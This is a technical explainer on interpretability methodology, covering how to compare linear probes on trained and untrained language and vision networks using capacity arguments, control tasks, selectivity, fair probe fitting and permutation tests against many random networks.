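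A smooth function gives similar values to inputs that lie close together. If the word embeddings are random, the vector for "keys" is no closer to the vector for "dogs" than to the one for "of", so two texts lie close together mainly when they share words. Random features can therefore help a probe generalise to new arrangements of words it has seen, but not from "keys" to "dogs".

Testing on new words therefore does not remove this source of decodability if the task is about how words combine. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture and width controls for it, because the untrained network has the same number of random features.

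### Enough coordinates to fit any labels

A probe can fit labels that have no relation to the input at all. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated how often this happens. Take N vectors with d coordinates, such that no d of them are linearly dependent, and label each one by tossing a fair coin. The probability that a linear classifier without an offset can separate the two classes perfectly is

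P(N, d) = 2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + ... + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one vector at a time. For each labelling of the first N vectors that a hyperplane can separate, if one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new vector, a tiny shift can put that vector on either side, so the labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise, it extends to only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given vector removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend to two is the count for N vectors in d − 1 dimensions. The count for N + 1 vectors in d dimensions is therefore the count for N in d dimensions plus the count for N in d − 1. Repeating this from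 a single vector, which has two possible labels, gives the formula.

The agreement example is a check on the formula. It has four points in a plane, and the offset acts as a third coordinate, so N is 4 and d is 3. The formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16, and the two exceptions are the labelling by agreement errors and its reverse. Adding the random feature r raises d to 4, which makes all 16 separable.

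For vectors with 768 coordinates, the probability drops from almost 1 to almost 0 within a narrow range:

| Labelled items N | Probability that random labels are separable |
|---|---|
| up to 768 | 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 (the chance of failure is below 1 in 10⁶²) |
| 1,450 | 0.99 |
| 1,536 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | almost 0 (below 1 in 10²³) |

The midpoint is at N = 2d, which Cover proposed as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. For vectors with 4,096 coordinates, that is 8,192 items.

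The capacity formula assumes that the vectors are in general position, and repeated words violate this. At the embedding layer, ignoring position, all occurrences of "keys" have the same vector. If 10,000 labelled occurrences come from only 700 different words, there are only 700 different vectors. A probe with 768 coordinates can then fit any labelling that gives each word one label, even though 10,000 examples are well over the capacity given by the formula. At later layers the vectors for a word differ with its context, but they may still form a tight cluster.

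All of this concerns accuracy on the training data. Cover also asked when a set of training vectors with random labels determines the class of a new vector. He called the new vector ambiguous if some of the separating hyperplanes put it in one class and some in the other. By his formula, about 96% of new vectors are ambiguous after 1,536 training vectors with 768 coordinates each. A perfect fit to random labels therefore gives almost no information about the classes of vectors in new positions.

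Memorising word labels improves accuracy on held-out data only when the same words appear in both the training and held-out data. Suppose that a property has two equally common classes, that a probe has memorised the one correct label for each training word, and that 95% of the held-out occurrences are of training words. The probe labels all of those correctly and gets half of the rest right by guessing, for an accuracy of 0.975. If the experimenter instead puts all occurrences of each word in either the training set or the test set, the same probe has to guess every test label and scores 0.5.

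Memorising whole texts does little to help a probe on new data, because whole texts seldom recur. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe for sentiment on 300 tweets. With a random-weight GPT-2, the probe scored 85.7% on those tweets but 57.8% on new ones. Using many more labelled items than coordinates reduces this overfitting, as does penalising large probe weights. Neither prevents a probe from learning one label per word if the words recur.

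### Random layers can compute more than a probe can read

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) asked whether random layers contain useful computations as well as supplying features. They froze the intermediate layers of a small transformer at their random initialization and trained only the input embeddings, including the position embeddings, and the output layer. Their main experiments used a two-layer network with 1,024-dimensional vectors and about 25 million frozen parameters.

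They began with four tasks. In modular addition, the network sees two numbers and has to give the remainder of their sum after division by 199. In the retrieval task, it sees up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by one of the markers again, and has to give the matching value. The others are adding two ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The test accuracies, as medians over ten random draws, were:

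| Task | Embeddings and output layer trained | Only output layer trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

A fully trained LSTM of the same width reached only 53% on ten-digit addition, so the result depends on the transformer architecture and not just on having many random units.

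A probe takes the network's vectors as they are, whereas training the embeddings changes the input to the random layers and so selects which of their many possible computations the network performs. The first column of results therefore does not measure what a probe can read. In modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers around a circle in a small subspace, as fully trained networks do. Zhong and Andreas concluded that training the embeddings steers the network into a subspace where the random layers already compute the required function.

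Training only the output layer is much closer to probing, and the random network did poorly when trained this way. On modular addition, it learned 47.9% of the training pairs but got only 0.4% of the held-out pairs right, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so it had memorised pairs without learning to add. It scored 92.3% on parentheses, but that task may need little more than counting. A transformer variant whose attention just adds up all the tokens so far scored 97.3% on it.

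Even with trained embeddings, random layers had limits. When the vectors had only 16 coordinates, accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained network of that size reached 97.2%. In memorising arbitrary associations, random layers stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.9 for a fully trained network. When used to model simple children's stories, the random transformer produced mostly grammatical but rambling text. With 512 coordinates, it predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained model with 32.

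Zhong and Andreas also trained embeddings to make one random transformer imitate another. The error rose sharply as the imitated network's vectors grew from 12 to 32 coordinates, which suggests that random layers can perform only computations that fit into a few dimensions.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) later proves a result for a transformer in which everything is random, even its embeddings. With a suitable prompt, such a transformer can reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples, weighted by their similarity to the new input. Here too, someone has to choose the input to suit the random weights, whereas a probing experiment uses ordinary sentences chosen before the weights are drawn.

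### What should remain hard without training

Untrained networks should do worst on properties that depend on combining distant words. If attention is nearly uniform, each word contributes about a fifth of the average in a five-word text and about a fiftieth in a 50-word text. A non-linear feature that responds to two particular words together depends roughly on the product of their shares, which is 0.04 in the shorter text and 0.0004 in the longer one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, far more than a random network has coordinates to mark them.

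The retrieval task fits this expectation. It requires finding an earlier copy of the marker and reading off the value next to it. Training only the output layer gave 17.7% accuracy, slightly better than the roughly 13% expected from guessing at random among the values in the sequence. The variant whose attention adds up the tokens also scored 17.7%.

Zhang and Bowman's comparison also supports this. With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was 3 percentage points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags, which describe how a word combines with the rest of its sentence. However, the gap could be larger on supertags because there were 1,327 of them, compared with 45 part-of-speech tags, and rare tags are harder to memorise.

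Facts that the text does not contain should be even harder for a probe to recover. In a fully random network, the vector for "Lisbon" identifies the word but does not encode where Lisbon is. A probe can memorise Lisbon's latitude from its training data, but this gives it no basis for predicting Porto's. Shared tokens can help slightly, because place names containing "San" or "burg" cluster in certain parts of the world.

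*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested a language model with random layers and found that a linear probe at the last layer could predict the coordinates of held-out places with an R² of about 0.38. This was possible because the embeddings came from the trained model and already contained geographical information, some of which the random layers passed on.

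## Choosing the untrained network and fitting the probes fairly

The network with random layers that could still locate places had kept its trained embeddings, so it was only partly untrained. Anyone comparing trained and untrained networks has to decide which weights to randomise, and that choice determines what a difference in scores means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names or uses all the options in this table:

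| Network compared with the trained one | What it keeps from training | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | nothing | Is the property easier to read after training than before it? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | the word vectors | Do the trained layers add to what the trained word vectors provide? |
| One block random | everything else | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
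| Trained vectors, randomly rotated | everything except the coordinate axes | Does the result depend on individual coordinates? |
| Early checkpoint | the first part of training | When did the property become readable? |

### Which weights to randomise

Randomising all the weights comes closest to testing whether next-token training makes concepts linear. The random weights should come from the procedure that initialised the real model, because training started from weights drawn that way. In some architectures, this isn't enough to define the untrained network. The image network ResNet-50, for example, also stores running averages of its activations from training. Kutluozen and colleagues left these averages at their starting values, because calibrating them on images would have exposed the untrained network to data. A probe read the positions of objects slightly better from the untrained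 ResNet-50 (R² = 0.95) than from the pretrained one (R² = 0.93).

A baseline that randomizes the layers but keeps the trained embeddings retains part of what training did, because next-token training also adjusts the embeddings, through gradients that start at the softmax. If words with similar meanings already have similar vectors, random layers will pass some of this similarity on, and it will be counted as part of the baseline rather than as an effect of training. The problem is worse in models such as GPT-2, which use a single matrix for both embeddings and unembeddings, because keeping that matrix also keeps the differences between token unembeddings that the log-odds explanation is about.

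Running both comparisons can show how much of the gain from training comes from the embeddings alone. Suppose a probe scores 0.60 on a fully random network, 0.75 on one with trained embeddings and random layers, and 0.85 on the trained model. Training raises the score by 0.25 in total, and trained embeddings alone give 0.15 of that. Reporting only the comparison with the trained-embedding network would make the gain from training look like 0.10.

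Randomising one block helps locate a computation, but the result is harder to interpret. Later blocks receive vectors unlike those they received in training, so a lower score at a later layer may reflect this disruption rather than a missing computation. Right after the randomised block, the residual stream still carries everything that earlier blocks added, so the score may hardly change even if the block normally does something important.

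Randomly rotating the hidden vectors cannot change a linear probe's score. If Q is a rotation matrix and w is the probe's weight vector, then (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h for every hidden vector h, so rotating the weights along with the vectors gives the same predictions. Rotation also preserves the length of w, so the result holds for probes with a penalty on that length. Rotation is a sensible control for claims about single neurons, and it can reveal errors in the code, but it cannot test whether training made a property linearly decodable.

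Probing early checkpoints shows how quickly a property becomes readable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. The probes had to distinguish sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Their accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, was 0.59 at step 0, 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000, and then stayed near 0.95.

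These checkpoints are a poor substitute for an untrained network. By step 1,000 the model had already trained on about two billion tokens. Other properties took longer to improve. Average accuracy reached 0.70 at step 2,000 for positive and negative adjectives, but only at step 6,000 for grammatical errors such as a misplaced auxiliary verb. A checkpoint at step 4,000 would therefore come after most of the improvement for adjectives but before much of the improvement for grammatical errors.

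### Baselines without a network

Word counts can be a stronger baseline than an untrained network. Reblitz-Richardson also trained classifiers on word counts, weighted so that rare words count for more (TF-IDF). On the morally loaded words, these classifiers scored 0.86, while probes on the untrained network (step 0) scored 0.59. Probes on the trained model scored 0.95, which is 0.36 higher than on the untrained network but only 0.09 higher than the word-count classifiers. On grammatical errors, the word-count classifiers scored 0.59.

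Kutluozen and colleagues made a similar comparison for images, using the raw pixels. They probed DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, for properties such as the position, size and colour of objects in four sets of artificial images. SVG-World, which they made themselves, contains drawn scenes with four people and two animals, and its probes predict 12 position coordinates. The scores are R²:

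| Images | Raw pixels | Untrained network | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| dSprites | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

In SVG-World, the pretrained network is far ahead of the untrained one, which looks like good evidence that training made position linear. But position was already almost perfectly linear in the pixels. Both networks lost some of this information, and the pretrained one lost less. Only on MPI3D did the pretrained network beat both baselines. (The pixel vectors had 3,072 coordinates and the network's vectors 768, so the pixel probes also had an advantage in width.)

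For text, the simplest equivalent is a rule that looks only at the word itself. Zhang and Bowman's rule, which gives each word its most frequent tag, scored 71.6% on supertags. If a probe does no better than this, the result does not show that the network adds information beyond the word's identity, even if the probe beats one trained on a random network.

### Random sentence encoders

Researchers used random networks as baselines for language before transformers became common. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. Zhang and Bowman report that untrained LSTMs in that paper outperformed many trained models on several of the tasks, including one that tests for which words a sentence contains.

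Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, then asked how well an encoder could do without any training of its own. They took pretrained word vectors and combined them in three ways: by multiplying each one by a random matrix and pooling the results, with a random LSTM, and with an echo state network, a recurrent network designed to work with fixed random weights. On top of each they trained a logistic regression for ten tasks. They compared the results with two well-known trained encoders: InferSent, which needs a large annotated dataset, and SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. Four of the ten tasks show the range of results:

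| Task | Averaged word vectors (300 coordinates) | Best random encoder (4,096) | InferSent (4,096) | SkipThought (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.3 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Type of question | 81.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| Entailment between sentences | 78.7 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Similarity of sentences | 70.5 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 68.9 |

Across all ten tasks, InferSent scored on average 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder. SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower, but it was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. These results show that training the encoder added little to what the word vectors already provided. They don't show that training is unnecessary, because the random encoders also used trained word vectors.

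The first two columns also differ in width. Wieting and Kiela argue that an encoder with 4,096 coordinates needs a baseline of the same width, since a wider input gives the classifier more parameters. When the pooling is an average, the random matrix cannot add information, because averaging the transformed word vectors gives the same result as transforming their average. Any improvement then has to come from how the classifier fits wider vectors. Other kinds of pooling, such as taking the maximum of each coordinate over the words, are non-linear and can create new features.

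Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, isolated the effect of vector width. They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for the grammatical relation between two words. ELMo's word vectors had half as many coordinates as its first LSTM layer, so Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled them by joining each vector to a copy of itself. This added no information, but the doubled vectors now beat the LSTM layer at most training-set sizes, up to about 2,000 examples. With all the data, doubling made almost no difference (72.9% compared with 72.7%), and the LSTM layer was well ahead at 85.7%.

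### How many labelled examples the probe gets

The amount of labelled data can decide whether an untrained network looks nearly as good as a trained one. When Zhang and Bowman cut this data to 1%, the best language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. The untrained LSTM had nearly matched that model on parts of speech, but it now fell below the most-frequent-tag rule, even though the rule itself now scored only 62.3% on supertags.

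Small training sets can also hide what a network has learned, as Kunz and Kuhlmann found with BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They compared probes on its sixth layer with probes on its input embeddings. The probes had to name the grammatical relation between two words or decide whether the words were directly related. With 4,096 training examples, the sixth layer was better on both tasks. The embeddings were better with up to 1,024 examples on the first task and up to 512 on the second.

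Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that a probe trained on few examples relies on simple clues, such as the word "the", and that these are easier to recognise in the embeddings than in later layers. A probe on an untrained network could rely on the same clues, because the network's vectors identify words clearly. No single training-set size is neutral, so a fair comparison reports accuracy for a range of sizes.

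### How the fit can favour one network

Fitting probes "in the same way" on every network can mean using the same settings or choosing them by the same procedure. Kutluozen and colleagues tried both on SVG-World. Their probes were ridge regressions, which add a penalty of α times the squared length of w to the squared error. At first they set α to 1 for all networks. Later they chose it separately for each network by cross-validation, which means fitting probes with many values of α on parts of the training data and keeping the value whose probes best predict the other parts.

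| Ridge penalty | Untrained R² | Pretrained R² | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Cross-validated | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

More than half of the original gap disappeared. The untrained networks' vectors had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained networks' vectors, so probes on them needed larger weights to produce the same predictions and incurred a larger penalty under the same fixed setting.

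A probe with a single feature shows the size of this effect. If the feature has variance v and there are n training examples, ridge regression multiplies the correct weight by k = nv/(nv + α). When the feature determines the property exactly, the resulting R² is 1 − (1 − k)². With n = 5,000 and α = 1:

| Feature variance v | nv | k | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

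Both features contain the same information, and the second is just the first on a smaller scale.

Probes without a penalty can have the same problem if their training stops after a fixed number of steps. In gradient descent, the change in w is proportional to h. Since the score is the product of w and h, it changes in proportion to the squared length of h. If the vectors are a tenth as long, the score changes a hundred times more slowly. Common optimisers such as Adam reduce this effect but don't remove it. Reblitz-Richardson trained every probe for 50 passes through the data at one learning rate. This may partly explain why the probes at step 0 did so much worse than word counts, although averaging the vectors over each sentence could also have contributed.

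The remedy is to rescale the vectors of each network to the same average size, choose the probe's penalty by cross-validation on the training data, and train the probe until its loss stops falling. Each network should also get the same amount of tuning. Wieting and Kiela's echo state networks beat the other two random encoders on eight of the ten tasks, and they attribute this mainly to the echo state networks having more settings to tune.

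### Choosing a layer and pooling the vectors

Scale also varies between the layers of one network. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of a coordinate grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise could be added to the vectors before the probe's accuracy fell below 0.6, and the limit seemed to be 7 to 15 times higher in late layers than in early ones. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's vectors reduced the ratio to about 2. A fixed ridge penalty could distort comparisons between layers in the same way.

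Picking the best layer after seeing the test scores introduces another bias. Suppose the probes on a trained network's 12 layers each have a true accuracy of 0.80, and sampling error adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 12 scores will be about 0.816 on average. Comparing that layer with the same layer of an untrained network therefore gives the trained network an advantage of about 1.6 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on separate validation data or by also taking the best layer of every untrained network.

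*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested the main directions of variation at every layer of a fully random BERT on 300 film reviews. Several directions had a nominally significant correlation with whether the review was positive, just because so many were tried without correcting for the number of tests.

Many properties belong to a whole sentence or image, so the researcher must also decide how to turn the vectors at many positions into one. With DINOv3, the researcher can use the vector at a special position that summarises the image or average the vectors of all the image patches. Using cross-validated penalties, Kutluozen and colleagues found a gap between pretrained and untrained networks of 0.25 for the summary position and 0.34 for the average.

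Probes on language models usually read either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. A trained model has learned to gather information at the last token, because it predicts the next one from there. In an untrained model, the vector at that position mostly reflects the last word. Using the last token therefore favours the trained model. That choice is reasonable if the claim is about the vector that produces the next-token prediction, as the log-odds explanation is. If the claim is about whether the information is linearly readable anywhere in the layer, it makes sense to choose the pooling separately for each network on validation data.

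### Test sets that hide a difference

Even a well-fitted probe can give misleading results if the test is too easy. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a classifier labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from their vectors alone. They counted the test items that also appeared in the training data, always with the same label, which a classifier could get right by memorisation. These made up 98% of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset, 87% in a dataset of names of people, places and organisations, and 5% in one about the roles that phrases play in an event.

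They then removed these items from the test sets and scored the same probes again. The table shows accuracies for linear probes on BERT, before and after. (The "before" values follow from the relative drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.)

| Task | Items removed | Trained / random, all items | Trained / random, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (English Web Treebank) | 90% | 94 / 63 | 80 / 26 |
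| Type of name (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 97 / 83 | 88 / 54 |
| Grammatical relation between two words (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 87 / 53 | 79 / 34 |
| Whether two words are directly related (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 69 / 66 | 64 / 63 |

In the first three rows, the random network lost far more than the trained one, so the gap between them grew by 11 to 23 points. Random networks lost more on 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test sets largely explain why trained and random networks often get similar scores.

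The last row does not fit this explanation. The gap was 3 points before the removal and 1 point after, so memorisation was not hiding a large difference there. A linear probe may be too simple for this task, since after the removal a probe with a hidden layer scored 87% on the trained network and 80% on the random one.

Removing every item that can be solved by memorisation will lower the score of any probe that memorises, whatever else it has learned. The remaining items are also unusual, because they are new to the probe or had more than one label in the training data. The larger gaps therefore show that the random network's score depended heavily on memorisation, but the 54-point gap does not measure how much training contributes to tagging ordinary text.

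Unequal classes can also hide a difference between the trained and random networks. In a dataset about whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the answer was "no" for 78% of the test pairs, so a probe could score 78% by always answering "no". On a balanced version, the linear probes scored 71% with the trained BERT and 60% with the random one.

A better approach is to build the test so that memorised words are of little use. Reblitz-Richardson did this with four kinds of sentence pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. Each probe was trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. Accuracy was 0.55 on the untrained network (step 0) and 0.83 at step 36,000, while a classifier using word counts reached 0.60.

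### Testing against many random networks

To allow for lucky and unlucky draws of the weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends drawing B random networks, fitting a probe to each, and computing

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

The null scores come from the random networks, and the observed score comes from the trained one. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be like another random draw, so each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to have the highest score. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network, so p can never be zero.

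Suppose the trained network scores 0.93:

| Random networks B | Null scores of 0.93 or more | p |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 20 | 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
| 100 | 4 | 5/101 = 0.0495 |
| 100 | 5 | 6/101 = 0.059 |

With 20 random networks, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all of them. With 100, it is still significant if up to four random networks do as well or better. The test is valid with any number of random networks, but more of them allow smaller p-values, which a researcher needs when testing many layers. Dividing the 5% level among 12 layers requires a p-value of at most about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. If each network, trained or random, is instead given a single score, its best over all layers, 20 random networks are enough.

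The random networks must be drawn independently, which rules out checkpoints from one training run because each develops from the one before. Randomly rotated networks are independent, but each gets exactly the observed score, so p is always 1.

The size of the gap between the trained and random networks should appear next to the p-value, because a small gap can still be significant. If the random networks all score between 0.898 and 0.902, a trained network at 0.91 will easily pass the test, although training added only about 0.01. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to BERT with B = 100, sentiment probes scored far above chance at every layer but did not significantly outperform probes on the random networks.

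The formula also covers only the randomness of the weights. All the networks share one test set, and with 500 items and an accuracy of 0.9, the sampling of test items alone gives each score a standard error of 1.3 points. To account for this, Kutluozen and colleagues resampled the test images 10,000 times and recomputed the difference between the pretrained and untrained networks on the same images each time. Where they had five untrained networks, they resampled those as well. Their estimate still covers only one trained network, and a general claim about the effect of training would need several training runs from different starting weights.

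### Can any baseline settle the matter?

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of these comparisons can show that a network contains linguistic structure. A probing study would have to rule out what they call the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words and learns the grammar from its labelled examples.

A single BERT vector contains information about nearby words, which a probe could use to learn that a word between "the" and "is" is usually a noun. Classifiers trained to name a neighbouring word from one vector, choosing among 8,282 words, were right 62% of the time for the next word and 51% for the previous word at the best layers. Accuracy fell to 24% for words two positions away and 15% for words three positions away. The input embeddings gave only 6 to 12%, so BERT's layers add a great deal of information about nearby words.

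A random network of the same architecture also mixes information from neighbouring words, and Kunz and Kuhlmann accept that it is a stronger control than random labels or plain word embeddings. But they point out that it differs from the trained network in many ways besides lacking linguistic structure. The trained network may compress the context better, or represent different parts of it, and either could help the probe even if the vectors contain no grammatical structure. They conclude that a suitable baseline probably cannot be found until researchers fully understand the network.

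Zhang and Bowman's results weaken this alternative in one case. Their untrained LSTM was better than the trained ones at identifying neighbouring words but worse at tagging, so the advantage of training in tagging cannot come from storing more information about which words are nearby. It could still come from storing that information in a more useful form. If "keys" and "dogs" have similar vectors after training, a probe that has seen one of them next to "are" can generalise to the other. Whether this counts as grammatical structure depends on the definition, and Kunz and Kuhlmann note that the line between extracting structure and learning a task is unclear.

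*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to proceed without settling that question, in which researchers state which null network they used and limit their conclusion to that comparison. Using a fully random network, they might conclude that training raised the accuracy of a linear probe for grammatical number at layer 12 from 0.80 to 0.95 on words the probe had not seen. That conclusion would hold whether the trained vectors encode number directly or just make the neighbouring words easier to use. Kunz and Kuhlmann allow such claims, since they accept that probes can indicate how easy a task is to learn from a network's vectors.

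The narrower conclusion is relevant to the theory that next-token training makes concepts linear, but it is incomplete. Much of the objection does not apply to the theory, which does not require any model, including BERT, to contain a grammarian's parse tree. But better access to neighbouring words could raise a probe's accuracy without creating the common direction the theory predicts.

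## Building a control task and reading selectivity

A control task can estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own labelled examples. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one does not show this.

### One random label per word type

Hewitt and Liang construct a control task from a real one, such as part-of-speech tagging, in five steps:

1. Keep the real task's sentences, its set of labels and its split into training and test data.
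2. Draw one label at random for every word type in the vocabulary. For tagging, the draw follows the frequencies of the real tags, so common tags stay common.
3. Give that label to every occurrence of the word, in the training and test data alike, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same network's vectors.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real task to get the selectivity.

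Suppose that 50% of the words in a corpus are nouns, 30% are verbs and 20% are determiners, and that the test set has 20 words:

| Word | Test occurrences | Real tag | Control label | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | determiner | noun | yes |
| keys | 4 | noun | verb | yes |
| open | 4 | verb | determiner | yes |
| watch | 4 | noun twice, verb twice | noun | yes |
| door | 2 | noun | noun | yes |
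| cabinet | 2 | noun | verb | no |

A probe that has memorised every training word gets 18 of the 20 control labels right. For "cabinet" it can only guess. The best guess is the most common label, "noun", which is right for half of all new words on average. The ceiling on control accuracy is therefore

18/20 + (2/20 × 0.5) = 0.95.

In this particular draw the guess is wrong, and the probe scores 0.90.

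The same memoriser would score 0.90 on the real task. It gets "cabinet" right by guessing "noun", but it mislabels half the occurrences of "watch" because it gives each word only one label and "watch" needs more than one. Its selectivity would be −0.05 on average. Selectivity can be negative because real tagging sometimes requires context and the control task never does.

Other tasks need a different kind of random rule. In one, the probe has to find the word on which a given word depends grammatically, so the possible answers vary with sentence length. For this task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word in the sentence or the last word in the sentence.

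### What the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang applied both tasks to the first LSTM layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared linear probes with probes that had a hidden layer:

| Probe | Tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
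| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes differ by 0.1 points on real tags but by more than 20 on random labels, so the hidden layer mostly added capacity for memorising. Giving either probe a ten-dimensional bottleneck made memorising harder and barely reduced tagging accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tagging, but dropout, a popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not do so reliably.

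Even the linear probe, when trained on random labels, got 71.2% of the test words right. Frequent words make up most of any text, so a probe can label much of it correctly by memorising the labels of a modest number of words.

Selectivity compares the difficulty of two labellings for one probe on one set of vectors. It doesn't divide the 97.2 into 26 points from the network and 71.2 from memorisation, because real tags can be easier to memorise than random ones. If nouns have similar vectors, one set of weights handles many of them at once, whereas random labels require the probe to separate each noun from its neighbours.

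### A near-tie between trained and untrained layers

The same paper combines a control task with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang ran an LSTM with random weights on ELMo's trained word embeddings, and fitted linear probes to its vectors and to both of ELMo's trained LSTM layers. Subtracting selectivity from tagging accuracy gives the control accuracies in the last column:

| Vectors | Tagging | Selectivity | Control task |
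|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on trained embeddings | 96.3 | 20.6 | 75.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 71.2 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 65.2 |

A probe on the second ELMo layer was only 0.3 points more accurate at tagging than a probe on random layers, but it was 10.5 points worse at learning random labels. It tagged words about as well even though it was less able to identify individual words. Hewitt and Liang infer that it must have relied on properties of the vectors that emerged in training, a contribution that tagging accuracy alone could easily miss.

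When the probe has a hidden layer, tagging accuracy is slightly higher on the untrained LSTM (97.1%) than on a trained ELMo layer (97.0%). Their control accuracies are 95.5% and 88.2%, respectively. On grammatical dependencies, training also improves accuracy on the real task. The simplest probe scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM, compared with 89.7% and 84.5% on the two ELMo layers. On the untrained LSTM, it scored higher with random labels (84.2%) than with real ones.

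The near-tie also has a less generous reading, because a layer can raise selectivity just by discarding information. Suppose one layer's vectors contain a coordinate for "noun or verb" plus a thousand coordinates that identify individual words, and the next layer keeps only the noun-or-verb coordinate. Tagging accuracy stays the same and control accuracy falls sharply, so selectivity rises even though the second layer has computed nothing new. ELMo's trained embeddings could already have contained the information about word classes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the probe on layer 2 depended less on individual words, but weaker evidence that the LSTM layers learned to encode parts of speech during training.

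### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Control tasks seem to isolate the probe. Since the labels are random, no network can have learned them, so any success should be the probe's own. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by running a control task on GPT-2 with pretrained weights and again with all the weights random. These are their results for a linear probe on the last layer:

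| GPT-2 weights | Tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| All random | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 points between the two rows, even though both use the same kind of probe. It therefore also depends on how easily the probe can tell words apart in a given network's vectors.

Li and colleagues noticed the problem because their own method ranked best on the untrained-network test but worst on selectivity. They had proposed replacing the probe with a trained prompt, a sequence of up to 200 artificial tokens placed before the input. On the random network, the prompt reached only 13.1% accuracy on tagging, barely more than the 12.6% from always giving the most frequent tag, so it seemed to learn very little by itself. Yet on the pretrained network it learned 74.5% of the control labels, more than either of the probes they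 tested.

Control accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with training. It was higher on Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM than on the trained layers, but lower on the random GPT-2 than on the pretrained one. The two models have different architectures, and only the LSTM kept its trained embeddings. Li and colleagues also trained each probe for only one pass through the data, so control accuracy on the random GPT-2 may have been lower partly because the probes were slow to fit its vectors.

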